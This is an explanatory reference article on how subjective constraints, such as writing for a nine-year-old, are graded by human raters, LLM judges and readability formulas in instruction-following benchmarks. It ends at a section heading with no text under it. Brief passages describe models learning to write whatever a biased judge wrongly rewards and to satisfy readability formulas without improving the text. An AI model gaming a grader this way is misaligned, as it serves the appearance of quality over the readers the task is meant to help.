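# Grading subjective constraints in language model evaluation: noise and bias in human and automated judges

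## What subjective constraints are and how they are graded

Instructions to a large language model often attach conditions to the reply, such as a word limit, a format, a tone, or a particular reader. Researchers who study instruction following call each condition a constraint, which a response can meet or fail. A constraint is objective if it has a settled test of compliance, often one that a program can run, and subjective if compliance depends on interpretation. Subjective constraints are graded by human raters or, often now, by a second language model, known as an LLM judge, that reads the response and decides whether it complies. Several widely used benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing models, use LLM judges to produce their scores.

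### One request, three constraints

Suppose a user asks a model to explain how vaccines work to a nine-year-old, in under 120 words, with a title.

A program can check the length by splitting the response at the spaces, counting the pieces and comparing the total with 120. It can also check the title once somebody has defined what a title looks like on the page, for instance a short first line with a blank line below it. A program cannot check the audience constraint this way. Readability formulas, which compute a school grade from the length of words and sentences, do not settle it either, for reasons given in the next section.

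Here is a plain answer, which the rest of this reference calls answer A:

> **How Vaccines Help Your Body**
>
> Germs are tiny things that can make you sick. Your body has helpers that fight germs, but they need time to learn what a new germ looks like. A vaccine lets them practise. It shows your body a harmless piece of a germ, or a very weak germ. Your helpers learn to spot it. If the real germ turns up later, they remember it and fight it fast, so you may get only a little sick, or not sick at all.

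And a more detailed one, answer B:

> **Training Your Immune System**
>
> Your immune system is a team of cells that hunts down germs. Some of these cells make antibodies, tiny Y-shaped proteins that stick to a germ and mark it for destruction. Making the right antibody for a new germ takes a week or more, and you can get very ill in that time. A vaccine safely introduces your immune system to a weakened germ, or just one piece of it. Your cells build antibodies, and some become memory cells that can last for years. When the real germ arrives, the memory cells recognise it and your body quickly makes antibodies before the germ can spread.

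Both answers have a title and are under the word limit, at 85 and 112 words including the title. But two raters could still grade them differently. A teacher who takes "to a nine-year-old" to mean "in words that most of the class already knows" would fail answer B for using "antibodies", "proteins" and "memory cells". A parent whose child reads science books would pass answer B because it explains its hardest term on the spot, and might find answer A babyish because it leaves out what the helpers are and why they remember. Both readings fit the request, which does not specify which nine-year-old it means or how much of the text the child has to follow without help.

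### Objective and subjective constraints

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses "a funny tone" as its example of an instruction whose underlying standard is unclear. Later papers make much the same distinction in other terms. *TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates hard constraints, which a deterministic program can verify, from soft constraints such as a professional tone, which require semantic understanding. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) discusses the broader category of ill-defined tasks, which have no fixed standard for success, so the grader has to rely on interpretation or on a preference the user never stated.

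Whether a constraint is subjective has little to do with how easy it is to state. The data company Surge AI gives a 300-character limit and a professional tone as examples of simple, explicit constraints. Both are easy to write down, but only the character limit is easy to check.

Objective constraints also have doubtful cases. Zhou and colleagues describe an instruction to end an email with a fixed postscript about liking cake. If a model writes the exact postscript but puts it in bold, the asterisks around it make a naive text comparison fail the response. They therefore report a loose score next to the strict one. The loose check passes a response if the original passes, or if it passes after removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, which makes eight versions in all. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, followed 83.57% of the instructions by the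 strict check and 85.37% by the loose one. The loose check can also pass responses that break a constraint. In the vaccine request, a response of 122 words that opens with a line such as "Sure, here is an explanation for a nine-year-old:" exceeds the limit, but it passes because removing that line brings the count below 120.

A programmer still made a judgement call about the cake and the opening line, but made it once, in advance, and the code applies it the same way to every response. With the nine-year-old, each rater makes the call anew.

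### From program checks to yes-or-no questions

Early evaluations of instruction following relied largely on human preferences or LLM judges, which *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) describes as costly and hard to reproduce. Zhou and colleagues responded with IFEval, a benchmark limited to instructions that code can check. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction, including word counts, required keywords, a ban on commas and output in JSON. The list includes writing a title only because the prompt requires the model to wrap it in double angle brackets, which a program can find.

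The restriction makes the scores repeatable but leaves much ungraded. In one of the published example prompts, the model must repeat the request word for word before suggesting a funny, easily remembered name for a new time zone. The code checks the repetition but not whether the name is funny.

In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, which experts wrote by hand, and had GPT-4 answer them. Their "style" category covers tone and audience, such as writing for "a young audience". One of the older, easier instructions in the set asks for a questionnaire that helps hotel guests write reviews, and Qin, Song and colleagues concede that people are unlikely to agree on what "helpful" means there.

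Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions and, by the count in *When Thinking Fails* (2025), over 5,300 scoring questions. Programs answer the questions that a rule can cover, and an LLM judge answers the rest. Later benchmarks also automated the splitting of instructions into questions. In *XIFBench* (2025), which tests instruction following in several languages, GPT-4o writes the yes-or-no questions, and two annotators check the questions for a tenth of the instructions.

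Both traditions are still in use. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses code to score models on IFEval and on IFBench, a harder successor with 58 types of constraint. For FollowBench, it uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge because that benchmark includes style and situation instructions, which code cannot verify.

### How common subjective constraints are in real requests

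Two collections of real requests suggest that users often ask for something subjective, so a benchmark probably can't ignore the problem.

In *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) studied conversations that users of AI assistants had shared publicly. Human checkers found constraints in about 30% of the English requests that did not concern code. The team then sorted the 1,055 constraints in their test set by hand. Tone or writing style made up 5.9%, target audience 2.4% (one example is a request for language "appropriate for a 5-year-old") and role-play another 2.4%. Word limits, a standard example of an objective constraint, made up 2.7%, so users in this sample specified an audience about as often as a word count. Only 6.3% of the constraints fit any of IFEval's 25 types, and 11 of those types never occurred.

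Tone, audience and role-play constraints add up to about 11%, which probably underestimates the subjective share. Some tone constraints, such as a demand for a rhyming poem, are partly checkable. But the larger categories hold many constraints that a reader has to judge. For example, "include something" contains a request to present both sides of an argument, and "include details" contains a request for explanations that are detailed but easy to understand. The larger categories also include a catch-all, which holds 28.8% of the constraints.

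*WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger set, built from questions that people typed into Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. The first version had 11,813 tasks with 29,874 distinct constraints, and the current one has 7,523 tasks with 24,731 constraints. In both versions, tasks have a little over three constraints on average. A language model sorted the constraints into eight types. The most common types cover what content to include or avoid and what to emphasise. Three other types consist mostly of constraints that no program can check: style and tone, persona and role, and general quality (coherence, clarity, accuracy).

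These types do not correspond exactly to the objective/subjective divide, and none is specifically for audience. The sorting can also be rough. For example, an instruction to keep a literature review "concise and academic" was classified under length. The collection does not show what fraction of all requests are constrained, because it includes only the tenth of tasks that a model was most certain involved constraints. It does show that people who set constraints tend to set several at once, of different kinds. One user asks the model to act as a yoga coach, to correct three listed mistakes and no others, and to be professional and encouraging.

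### The grading procedure

Most of these benchmarks grade a response in the same four steps, though they differ in the details.

1. **Split the instruction into rubric items.** A rubric item is a single criterion, usually a yes-or-no question. The vaccine request gives four: Does the response explain how vaccines work? Is it suitable for a nine-year-old? Does it have fewer than 120 words? Does it have a title?
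2. **Give the judge its material.** The judge receives the original instruction, the response and an item.
3. **Collect a verdict.** The judge answers yes or no, which the benchmark records as 1 or 0. Where a rule can decide the item, a program may take the judge's place.
4. **Aggregate.** The usual score is the share of items met.

Answer B scores 75% if the teacher grades it, meeting three of the four items, and 100% if the parent does. The scores differ only because the two graders disagree on one subjective item.

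Errors can enter at the first step, when an instruction is split into separate items. When Ferraz and colleagues used GPT-4 for the splitting, reviewers had to correct or rewrite 42.4% of the 302 instructions they inspected, because the model had missed a constraint, invented one or combined two. Lior and colleagues reported better results, though their standards may have been less strict. On 100 tasks, annotators gave their automatic splits average marks above 4.6 out of 5 for correctness, completeness and independence. The score also depends on what counts as an item. The list above includes the basic task of explaining vaccines, as InFoBench and ComplexBench would. Ferraz and colleagues keep the task separate and grade only the constraints, which would lower the teacher's score from 75% to 67% for the same response and the same judgments.

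The second step can also be done in several ways. Lior and colleagues give the judge each constraint separately. Qin and colleagues ask their questions one after another in a single conversation, so GPT-4 sees its earlier answers when it gives the next one. In other designs, the judge gets the whole list at once or writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

Qin and colleagues allow no partial credit. If an instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and one review runs to two sentences, the verdict is no. This rule is easy to apply when counting sentences, but in the nine-year-old example it is unclear what a small deviation would be (one hard word, or three?), so the judge has to supply a threshold.

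How a benchmark combines item verdicts can change its score substantially. Suppose one response meets all four of its items and another meets four of ten. Qin and colleagues pool the items over the whole benchmark, which gives eight of fourteen, or 57%. Lior and colleagues compute the share for each task and then average, which gives 70%. A strict score, which counts only responses that meet every item, gives 50%. Wen and colleagues add the rule that an item fails automatically if an item it depends on has failed. In their worked example, the instruction asks for one kind of description of the Mona Lisa if the painting contains an animal and another kind if it does not. A response that gets the animal wrong fails that item and the six that depend on it. A mistaken verdict early in such a chain therefore distorts the score far more than one at the end.

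### Yes or no, a rating, or a comparison

Three common grading formats are binary verdicts, rating scales and pairwise comparisons. On a rating scale, the grader gives a response a number, typically from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two responses or declares a tie.

With a binary question about the vaccine answers, the grader decides only whether answer B suits a nine-year-old. An answer that is slightly too hard and a page of an immunology textbook both get a no, so the grade doesn't distinguish them. A rating can, but two graders who hold the same opinion of answer B may write down a 3 and a 4. In a comparison, the grader decides only whether A or B suits the child better, so no threshold is needed, but the result doesn't show whether both answers are fine or neither is. Qin and colleagues also object that the number of comparisons grows with the square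 of the number of models, and they fault overall ratings for not explaining why a response got its score.

They also tested ratings against binary items. Three experts first rated five models' responses to 50 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5, then answered the yes-or-no questions about the same responses. Both results were converted into judgments of which of two models had done better, and the experts' agreement beyond chance was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.28 for the ratings and 0.53 for the binary items. This is a clear advantage for splitting, but the sample was small, and the experts always did the ratings first, so they knew the responses better when they answered the questions.

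### Noise, bias, reliability and validity

Grades can be wrong because of noise or bias, which call for different remedies. Noise is variation with no consistent direction. For example, a judge that grades answer B ten times might call it suitable seven times and unsuitable three times. This can happen because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Zhou and Shbita report that ComplexBench scores change by up to 2% when the same judge regrades the same responses with different random seeds.

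Bias is error in a consistent direction. A judge that treats scientific vocabulary as a sign of quality, for example, would pass answer B all ten times, along with every other answer that mentions antibodies, even those a child couldn't follow. Averaging repeated judgments reduces noise but not this bias, because the judge makes the same error each time.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgements of the same response agree. Validity is the degree to which a judgement measures what it is supposed to measure, which here is whether a nine-year-old could follow and use the explanation. The biased judge is perfectly reliable but not very valid. A grader is unlikely to be valid unless it is fairly reliable, but reliable graders can easily lack validity, so getting the same verdict repeatedly is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

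Program checks can also be reliable without measuring what a benchmark is meant to measure. Zhou and Shbita tested a mock model that replies "AAA" to everything. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a very early language model. The checks are about as reliable as checks can be, and they graded "AAA" correctly, since it contains no commas and stays under most word limits. The score is a valid measure of compliance with those rules, but not of following instructions in the ordinary sense. According to Ferraz and colleagues, program checks vary very little but push a benchmark towards unrealistic requests, while an LLM judge adds some variation but can grade what users really ask for. That seems right, but it leaves out the biases that the judge may have.

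The terms "noise" and "bias" fit the teacher and the parent less well. Each might give the same verdict every time, in which case neither would be noisy, and calling one of them biased assumes that the other has the correct idea of a nine-year-old. Researchers still need something to score a judge against, and they normally use a human label, which is either one rater's verdict or the majority verdict of several. For the audience item, that label may depend on which raters were on the panel as much as on the text.

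### Who uses the grades

Benchmark builders use the grades to publish scores and rank models. Developers consult those scores, or run the same procedure on their own prompts, when they choose a model for a product. An error that affects every candidate equally may not matter much to them, because it doesn't change the ranking. But a judge that favors answers like B could change the ranking if one candidate tends to write that way.

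Training pipelines are the third user of verdicts, and they use far more of them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses and is trained to make the highly rewarded ones more likely. Zeng and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which programs supply the reward for hard constraints and an LLM judge supplies it for soft ones. Soft constraints make up 77.7% of the constraints in the 22,000-example training set they use. A biased judge can therefore distort the model's writing as well as its ranking, because the model can learn to write whatever the judge wrongly rewards. Ferraz and colleagues use a judge after training, while the model is answering a request. The judge reads a draft, lists the constraints it missed and sends it back for revision. A wrong verdict on whether the draft suits a nine-year-old then changes the explanation the child reads.

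## Why no formula settles whether a text suits a nine-year-old

The teacher and the parent who disagree about answer B could both read it three times and still disagree, because "suitable for a nine-year-old" covers several requirements and the request does not specify whose opinion counts. Readability formulas measure only a small part of what the two adults are arguing about, so they cannot settle the disagreement.

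### What the constraint bundles together

To understand either vaccine answer, a child first has to decode it, which means turning the letters into words quickly enough to follow the sentence. Answer B is harder to decode because it uses "antibodies" three times, a four-syllable word that many nine-year-olds will never have seen in print.

A child who can decode every word may still lack the knowledge the text assumes. Answer B, for example, never explains what a cell is. In *Classroom AI* (2026), Oh, Whang and colleagues trained six versions of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer questions at six school levels, then asked adults to rate the answers. One rater gave the lowest mark for comprehensibility to an answer that explained a piece of networking software to children in the first two grades. The rater didn't object to the writing, but thought that "lower elementary students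 will struggle with the concept itself".

A text can also be hard because of how it fits together. *Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) describes *Don't Forget the Bacon*, a children's book about a boy who repeats his mother's shopping list to himself and gets it wrong. Most of the words have one syllable, and a readability formula puts the book at grade 2.7. Some fourth graders still find it hard, because they have to work out when the boy is rehearsing the list and when he is trying to find his mistake.

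Interest matters too, since a bored child stops reading, and answer A might bore the parent's child. Children also react differently to tone, so one will find "helpers" friendly and another will find it babyish.

Whether a text suits a nine-year-old also depends on what a child that age ought to read. Answer B mentions that "you can get very ill" while the body is still making antibodies. This is true and helps to explain the point of a vaccine, but it might frighten a child whose brother is in hospital. Adding how many children measles used to kill would make the answer more informative still, but parents would disagree about whether it was suitable.

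These requirements can conflict. Defining "antibodies" in the text supplies missing knowledge but gives the child 13 more words to decode. A benchmark could show what a rater objected to by replacing its single rubric item with five, one for each requirement. But each would still be a subjective constraint, and somebody would have to decide whether an answer that is clear but babyish passes.

### Which child, whose verdict, what pass mark

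Nine-year-olds vary widely in how well they read. *Reading Fluency Essential for Comprehension* (Hasbrouck, 2025) reproduces American norms for reading an unfamiliar text aloud. At the start of fourth grade, when most pupils are nine, a child at the 90th percentile reads 153 words correctly per minute, the median child 94, and a child at the 10th percentile 60. At those speeds, answer B would take the fast reader about 45 seconds and the slow reader nearly two minutes.

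Reading comprehension also varies among nine-year-olds. According to Chalkbeat's *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students but warning signs* (2026), high scorers on the national long-term tests can understand complex material and unfamiliar ideas, while low scorers can follow brief instructions. The group's reading ability changes over time. The average reading score of nine-year-olds was 4 points higher in 2025 than in 2022, on a 500-point scale, according to NAEP's *Average Scores and Percentiles*. Weaker readers improved, while middling and stronger readers showed no significant change.

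The request also doesn't specify who decides whether the text is suitable. The child knows best whether it was boring, but may wrongly believe they understood it and can't judge whether they should have read it. A parent knows their own child well, and a teacher, who has seen many children, may judge the text by the slowest reader in the class. Evaluators usually consult none of them. The 208 people who rated answers for Oh and colleagues had all finished high school, and most were university students who had to imagine what a younger reader would think of the text.

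Even a single judge deciding for a single child needs a pass mark. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, had to choose one when they graded training manuals for the US Navy. They gave 531 sailors a standard reading test and then passages from the manuals with every fifth word missing. They assigned a passage to a grade if half of the sailors who read at that grade could fill at least 35% of the gaps. Earlier research had found such a score comparable to 75% on a multiple-choice test. That standard is sensible, but a stricter one would have given the same passages a higher grade.

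Raters who receive no standard have to use their own. In a test of *DLM-SWAI* (2026), a method for steering a language model towards a reading level, three annotators sorted the generated texts into elementary, intermediate and advanced. One annotator's labels matched the intended level 48% of the time, another's 90% and the third's 70%. Their match rates were closest on the elementary texts, where the lowest was 80%, and ranged from 30% to 85% on the intermediate texts.

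### What a sharper definition can fix

Some of this disagreement comes from vagueness, and a sharper definition would reduce it. Suppose the request said that an American child with a median reading score, who has never heard of antibodies, should be able to answer three out of four questions after one reading. A researcher could then test both vaccine answers on a class. The teacher and the parent might find that their dispute was partly factual, since neither knows how many children would follow answer B.

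Other disagreements would remain after the trial. The parent may think that a good explanation should challenge a child, and the teacher that every child in the class should be able to follow it. Both could accept that 60% of the class follows answer B and still give opposite verdicts. They may also agree on the facts about the measles deaths and on how a child would react to them, but disagree on whether the answer is suitable.

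If a definition adopts one of these views, raters who follow it will agree more often. This makes the grades more reliable but doesn't help a user who holds the other view. Differences between children raise a similar problem. A rule can specify the median reader as the model's audience, but the slowest reader in the class still can't follow the text.

### What the Flesch-Kincaid formula measures

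A readability formula avoids all these choices, or at least makes them in advance. Kincaid and colleagues derived the best-known one from their Navy results. They took the two ratios in an older formula by Rudolf Flesch, a writer on plain English, and calculated the weights that best predicted the grades of their passages:

> grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

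Each extra word in the average sentence adds 0.39 of a grade, and each extra tenth of a syllable in the average word adds 1.18 grades. A result of 4 means the text suits an American fourth grader.

The formula's results for the two vaccine answers look reasonable. Without its title, answer A averages 13.5 words per sentence and 1.17 syllables per word, which gives grade 3.5. Answer B averages 17.5 words and 1.38 syllables, which gives grade 7.5. A school that used the formula with a limit of grade 4 would agree with the teacher on both.

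But suppose an editor cuts the explanation of antibodies from answer B, so that the sentence ends at "Some of these cells make antibodies." The formula's grade falls to 6.7 because the sentence is shorter, even though the answer no longer explains the word to a child who doesn't know it.

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that readability formulas can disagree with readers. People gave one summary of medical research for lay readers 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, while most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The summary names acute respiratory distress syndrome and explains that it is a very serious lung disease. Across 60 such summaries, Flesch-Kincaid grades had a correlation of only 0.16 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

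Two short texts show the errors at their most extreme.

| Text | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bond may be called at par. If it does, you lose the yield." | 14 ÷ 2 = 7 | 14 ÷ 14 = 1 | 2.73 + 11.80 − 15.59 = −1.06 |
| "Caterpillars turn into butterflies." | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 | 1.56 + 29.50 − 15.59 = 15.47 |

By these figures, the text about bond redemption is at a preschool reading level, while the text about caterpillars is suited to students in their last years of college.

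The formula uses syllables to estimate how unfamiliar a word is. This works on average, because rare words tend to be long, but "caterpillar" and "butterfly" are long words that small children know. The text is also so short that these two words dominate its average. In a full page about caterpillars, the ordinary short words would lower the grade.

A full page like the bond example could still get a grade near zero, because "bond", "called", "par" and "yield" are short, common words with special meanings in finance. Some formulas look words up in a list instead of counting syllables. The Dale-Chall formula uses a list of about 3,000 words that most fourth graders know. This would help with long familiar words but not with the bond example, because the list doesn't distinguish between a word's senses. UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019) gives the example of "cookie", which the fourth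 graders behind the list knew as something to eat, not as a file that a website stores.

Word order and meaning don't affect the formula's score either. Warburton and Brookes (2025) compared two sentences that each contain every letter of the alphabet. "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" scores at grade 2.3, and "Cwm fjord-bank glyphs vext quiz" scores at grade 0.5.

The formula was also based on data from above a nine-year-old's grade level. The sailors' reading test scores ran from grade 6 to grade 16, and the easiest passage came out at 5.5, so answer A's score of 3.5 is an extrapolation. Kincaid and colleagues noticed that Flesch's original scale had a slightly different slope at seventh grade and below, but they set this aside because most Navy reading was harder than that.

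Even within its range, the formula missed by several grades on some of the passages used to fit it. A passage on when to salute had a measured grade of 5.8, but the formula gives 9.3. For a passage on how fibre rope is made, the measured grade was 16.1 and the formula gives 11.8. The formula has no term for what a reader already knows. Most of the sailors had joined within the previous six months, and they probably found the first passage easy because they had been saluting every day.

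### An early attempt to grade audience fit by formula

Researchers have nevertheless used such formulas to decide whether language models can write for a given reader. An early study, *Know Your Audience* (Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023), put 100 science questions to four models: ChatGPT, GPT-3, Flan-T5 and BigScience T0. One question asked how vaccines work and how they have affected public health. Each question had 21 versions, one with no stated audience and 20 that specified an age, education level, difficulty or broad group such as "kids". Running each version four times on each model produced 33,600 answers.

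Rooein and colleagues graded the answers with Flesch's older Reading Ease score, which uses the same two ratios but gives higher numbers to easier texts. Each audience had a target range, from 90–100 for an 11-year-old down to 0–30 for readers of 22 or 23. On average, about 15% of the answers fell in the target range, and the researchers concluded that the models did not adapt well to their readers.

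The seven age ranges divide the scale from 0 to 100 between them, so a model that ignored the requested age completely would hit the target for about one age in seven, or 14%. The 15% result therefore doesn't mean that 15% of the answers suited their audience. As far as the formula can measure, ChatGPT hardly adapted its answers to the requested age. They averaged 17.3 for 11-year-olds and 17.5 for readers of 22 or 23, so all of them were in range for the oldest group and none for any other.

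To test whether the formula was missing something, Rooein and colleagues trained a classifier, a small language model called BERT, to predict the intended audience from the answer alone. It separated ChatGPT's answers for kids from its answers for adults almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which counts both misses and false alarms) of 0.95 out of 1. Yet both sets of answers had the same average Reading Ease, 17.01, so ChatGPT was changing something for children that the formula did not register. The change may have been better examples or only a different greeting, and the classifier can't show which. The classifier almost completely failed to tell the narrower age and education groups apart.

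The study had no human readers, so it could not show whether an answer suited any reader. Its published table of target ranges also starts at age 11, which leaves out nine-year-olds. An answer could also score well without being good. Flan-T5 and BigScience T0 came closer to the younger ranges than ChatGPT largely because they replied in a single sentence of 12 to 14 words, and their replies were wrong in the one example the paper prints in full.

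Rooein and colleagues wrote that the low figure might be due to the metrics as well as the models, and that learning involves far more than ease of reading. Later work has sometimes left out these caveats. *EduAdapt* (2025), a benchmark of grade-level answers across all of American schooling, cites the study as evidence that models often fail to adapt their explanations to a grade. That may well have been true of the models of 2023, but Reading Ease scores alone can't establish it.

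### Testing formulas against human labels

In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with people that the earlier design lacked. They first examined the reasons people gave for their verdicts, using ELI-Why, a set of GPT-4's answers to 299 "why" questions, with elementary, high-school and graduate versions of each answer. Three raters had judged the level of every explanation and written down why.

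Two of the researchers sorted the reasons given for 90 explanations, 30 at each level, into five categories: wording, sentence structure, examples and analogies, depth of detail, and where the content belongs in the school curriculum. A reason could fall into several categories. The two researchers' choices overlapped by 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the categories were fairly easy to apply.

Raters cited wording most often at every level. One wrote, "Words like adherence are too advanced for elementary school". Raters mentioned examples and analogies mostly when they judged a text to be at elementary level. They cited the curriculum far more often for the two higher levels. One rater, for instance, placed an explanation at high-school level because it mentioned Alzheimer's disease, which seemed "outside the understanding of a typical 4th grader", and brain waves, which belong to high-school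 science.

A formula uses word length as a proxy for wording and sentence length as a proxy for sentence structure. It does not measure how good an analogy is or in which year schools teach a topic. The coding covers only one dataset, and the reasons people gave may not be their actual reasons. Still, it suggests that formulas leave out things that raters consciously look for.

Belem and colleagues then tested 15 traditional metrics, including Flesch-Kincaid and simple counts, and six metrics that use a language model. Three of the six used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, as a judge. One chose between the three school levels without seeing any examples, another did so after seeing five, and the third rated ease of reading on a scale up to 100. The other three were smaller models that their developers had trained specifically to score texts.

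The test used five datasets:

- **Scientific Papers** has 180 summaries of research, which a science writer prepared at three levels.
- **CLEAR** has thousands of excerpts from books and websites, of which the test used 1,000. Their scores come from about 111,000 comparisons by 1,100 people.
- **ELI-Why (GPT-4)** has 897 explanations with the raters' majority verdicts.
- **ELI-Why (human)** has 117 answers written by people and sorted into the same three levels.
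- **ScienceQA** has science lessons for grades 1 to 12, of which the test used 2,295.

For each dataset, Belem and colleagues calculated a Kendall correlation between metric and label. This statistic compares the texts two at a time and counts how often the metric and the label put them in the same order. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. The table gives selected results without their signs, because some metrics go up with difficulty and others go down. The last column gives each metric's average rank over the five datasets, where 1 would be best.

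| Metric | Scientific Papers | CLEAR | ELI-Why (GPT-4) | ELI-Why (human) | ScienceQA | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no examples | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| LLM judge, rating up to 100 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| LLM judge, five examples | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 3.2 |
| Model trained to score required expertise | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 4.2 |
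| Number of difficult words | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 8.6 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 11.6 |
| Number of syllables | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 13.2 |
| Number of words | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 17.0 |

The LLM judges did best overall, with average ranks of 2.4 to 3.2. The best traditional metric, a count of difficult words, averaged 8.6 and ranked above every formula. But one of the trained language models, which scores clarity and ease of understanding, averaged 21.0, below all the formulas. Belem and colleagues suggest that nearly all the texts were clear and grammatical, so the model gave most of them the same score.

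The judges were also far from perfect. A correlation of 0.49 means that, ignoring ties, the judge and the label put about three in four pairs of texts in the same order. The wording of the prompt also changed what the judge responded to. When asked to rate texts on a scale up to 100, it marked them down for numbers and for names such as *The Barber of Seville*. When asked to choose between levels, it reacted more to scientific terms and equations. On ScienceQA, 81% of the judge's ratings fell on three values, which leaves little room to distinguish a fourth-grade lesson from a fifth-grade one.

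Simple counts look better than they should in the table's results for GPT-4's explanations. Syllable count has a correlation of 0.47 with the raters' labels, almost level with the 0.49 of the judge without examples and above the 0.43 of the judge with five. The explanations that raters placed at a higher level also tended to be longer, probably because they went into more detail, so any measure that grows with length will correlate with the labels. Word count alone reaches 0.46. Flesch-Kincaid, which uses averages and so largely cancels out length, reaches only 0.37.

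In the answers written by people, the correlation falls to 0.15 for the number of words and 0.28 for syllables, while the judge's correlation rises to 0.73 and Flesch-Kincaid's to 0.58. A metric can look accurate because of one model's writing habits and fail on text from another source. Some of the judge's 0.49 may also come from length, since Belem and colleagues did not compare explanations of equal length.

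The labels also differ in what they record. In ScienceQA the label is the grade the lesson was meant for, and in Scientific Papers it is the level the science writer was aiming for. The raters of the GPT-4 explanations judged the texts themselves, but they were adults guessing at the level of other readers. None of the five datasets records whether a child understood anything. A judge that matches these labels has learned what level adults tend to assign to a text, which is useful but does little to help the parent and the teacher work out whether a child will understand it.

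### The case for formulas

Readability research still uses formulas far more often than LLM judges. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, searched for studies published in 2025 that applied an automatic measure and found 337 that used formulas and five that prompted a language model.

Habit is part of why people still use formulas, but formulas also have advantages. The same program always gives the same text the same grade, and anybody can check the calculation by hand. The calculation takes one line of code and almost no computing power, whereas Grossman and Chen ran their largest model on three data-centre processors. If the grade is too high, the writer can see whether long words or long sentences caused it. An LLM judge may give a reason for its rating, but that reason may not be what produced the rating.

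Formulas may also avoid a weakness of LLM judges. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) used both to score the abstracts of a leading AI conference from 1987 to 2024. By every formula, the abstracts had become harder to read. Six language models rated them as about equally readable until 2022 and much more readable once AI writing assistants became available. The paper attributes this to the judges giving too much credit for the smooth prose that such assistants produce. It recommends combining formulas with human judgements rather than relying on a single LLM judge.

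The gap in accuracy also depends on the judge's prompt. Grossman and Chen tested formulas and LLM judges on 14 datasets in six languages. The best formula for each dataset averaged 0.599, on a scale that mixes correlations with the share of correct comparisons, and an LLM judge with an older prompt style averaged 0.595. A method that combined an improved prompt with a formula reached 0.74 and beat the formulas on all 14 datasets. So the formulas' counts seem to contain some information that the judge misses or weighs badly.

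All these scores measure agreement with labels, though, and some tests of actual reading give worse results. Bruce and colleagues cite a review in which only 39 of 65 studies found that formulas predicted how well or how fast people read. In one study of nine sets of test instructions, naval cadets tended to find the versions with better Reading Ease scores harder to understand. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) measured how easily adults read texts by following their eye movements. Leading language models predicted this poorly, as did formulas and commercial systems. Simple properties of words that psychologists use to predict reading times did better.

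Bruce and colleagues' conclusion that formulas never improve on intuition seems too strong for a benchmark with thousands of answers, where nobody is available to judge each one by intuition. If a model answers the vaccine request with a page from an immunology textbook, a formula will flag it immediately and at almost no cost. Flesch made only modest claims for his own formula, and in a passage that Caslon quotes, he hoped readers would expect no "more than a rough estimate".

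A benchmark could therefore use a formula with a generous limit as a first filter. For a nine-year-old, it might fail anything above grade 10 and send the rest to a judge. Answer B, at 7.5, would reach the judge, who could consider whether its definitions make up for its long words. This roughly follows Zhou and Shbita's advice to use rules for properties that a program can decide and LLM judges for narrow questions about meaning. Very short answers would have to skip the filter, or the caterpillar example would fail. The filter can't replace the judge, because the bond example would pass it.

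The filter works best if the model that wrote the answer was not trying to satisfy it. Bruce and colleagues describe how editors adapted a school text to suit the formulas. The original said that a burned tree "will heal its own wounds by growing new bark", and the editors split this into two sentences. The change lowers the passage's Flesch-Kincaid grade from 8.3 to 3.3. But the new version no longer states that the tree heals by growing bark, so the child has to work it out.

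A language model can learn the same trick on a much larger scale. Oh and colleagues used seven formulas to choose the training examples for their six models, then used the same seven to measure success. The models hit the target grade 35.64 percentage points more often than ordinary prompting did. Adults tended to rank the answers in the intended order, with a Kendall correlation of 0.76, so the training changed more than just the formula scores. However, a rater can put six answers in order without deciding whether the one for third and fourth graders is easy enough. Grossman and Chen acknowledge the same limit in their own tests, which check whether a method orders texts correctly but not whether a text it places in fifth grade belongs there.

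## How agreement is measured and how grading errors change a score

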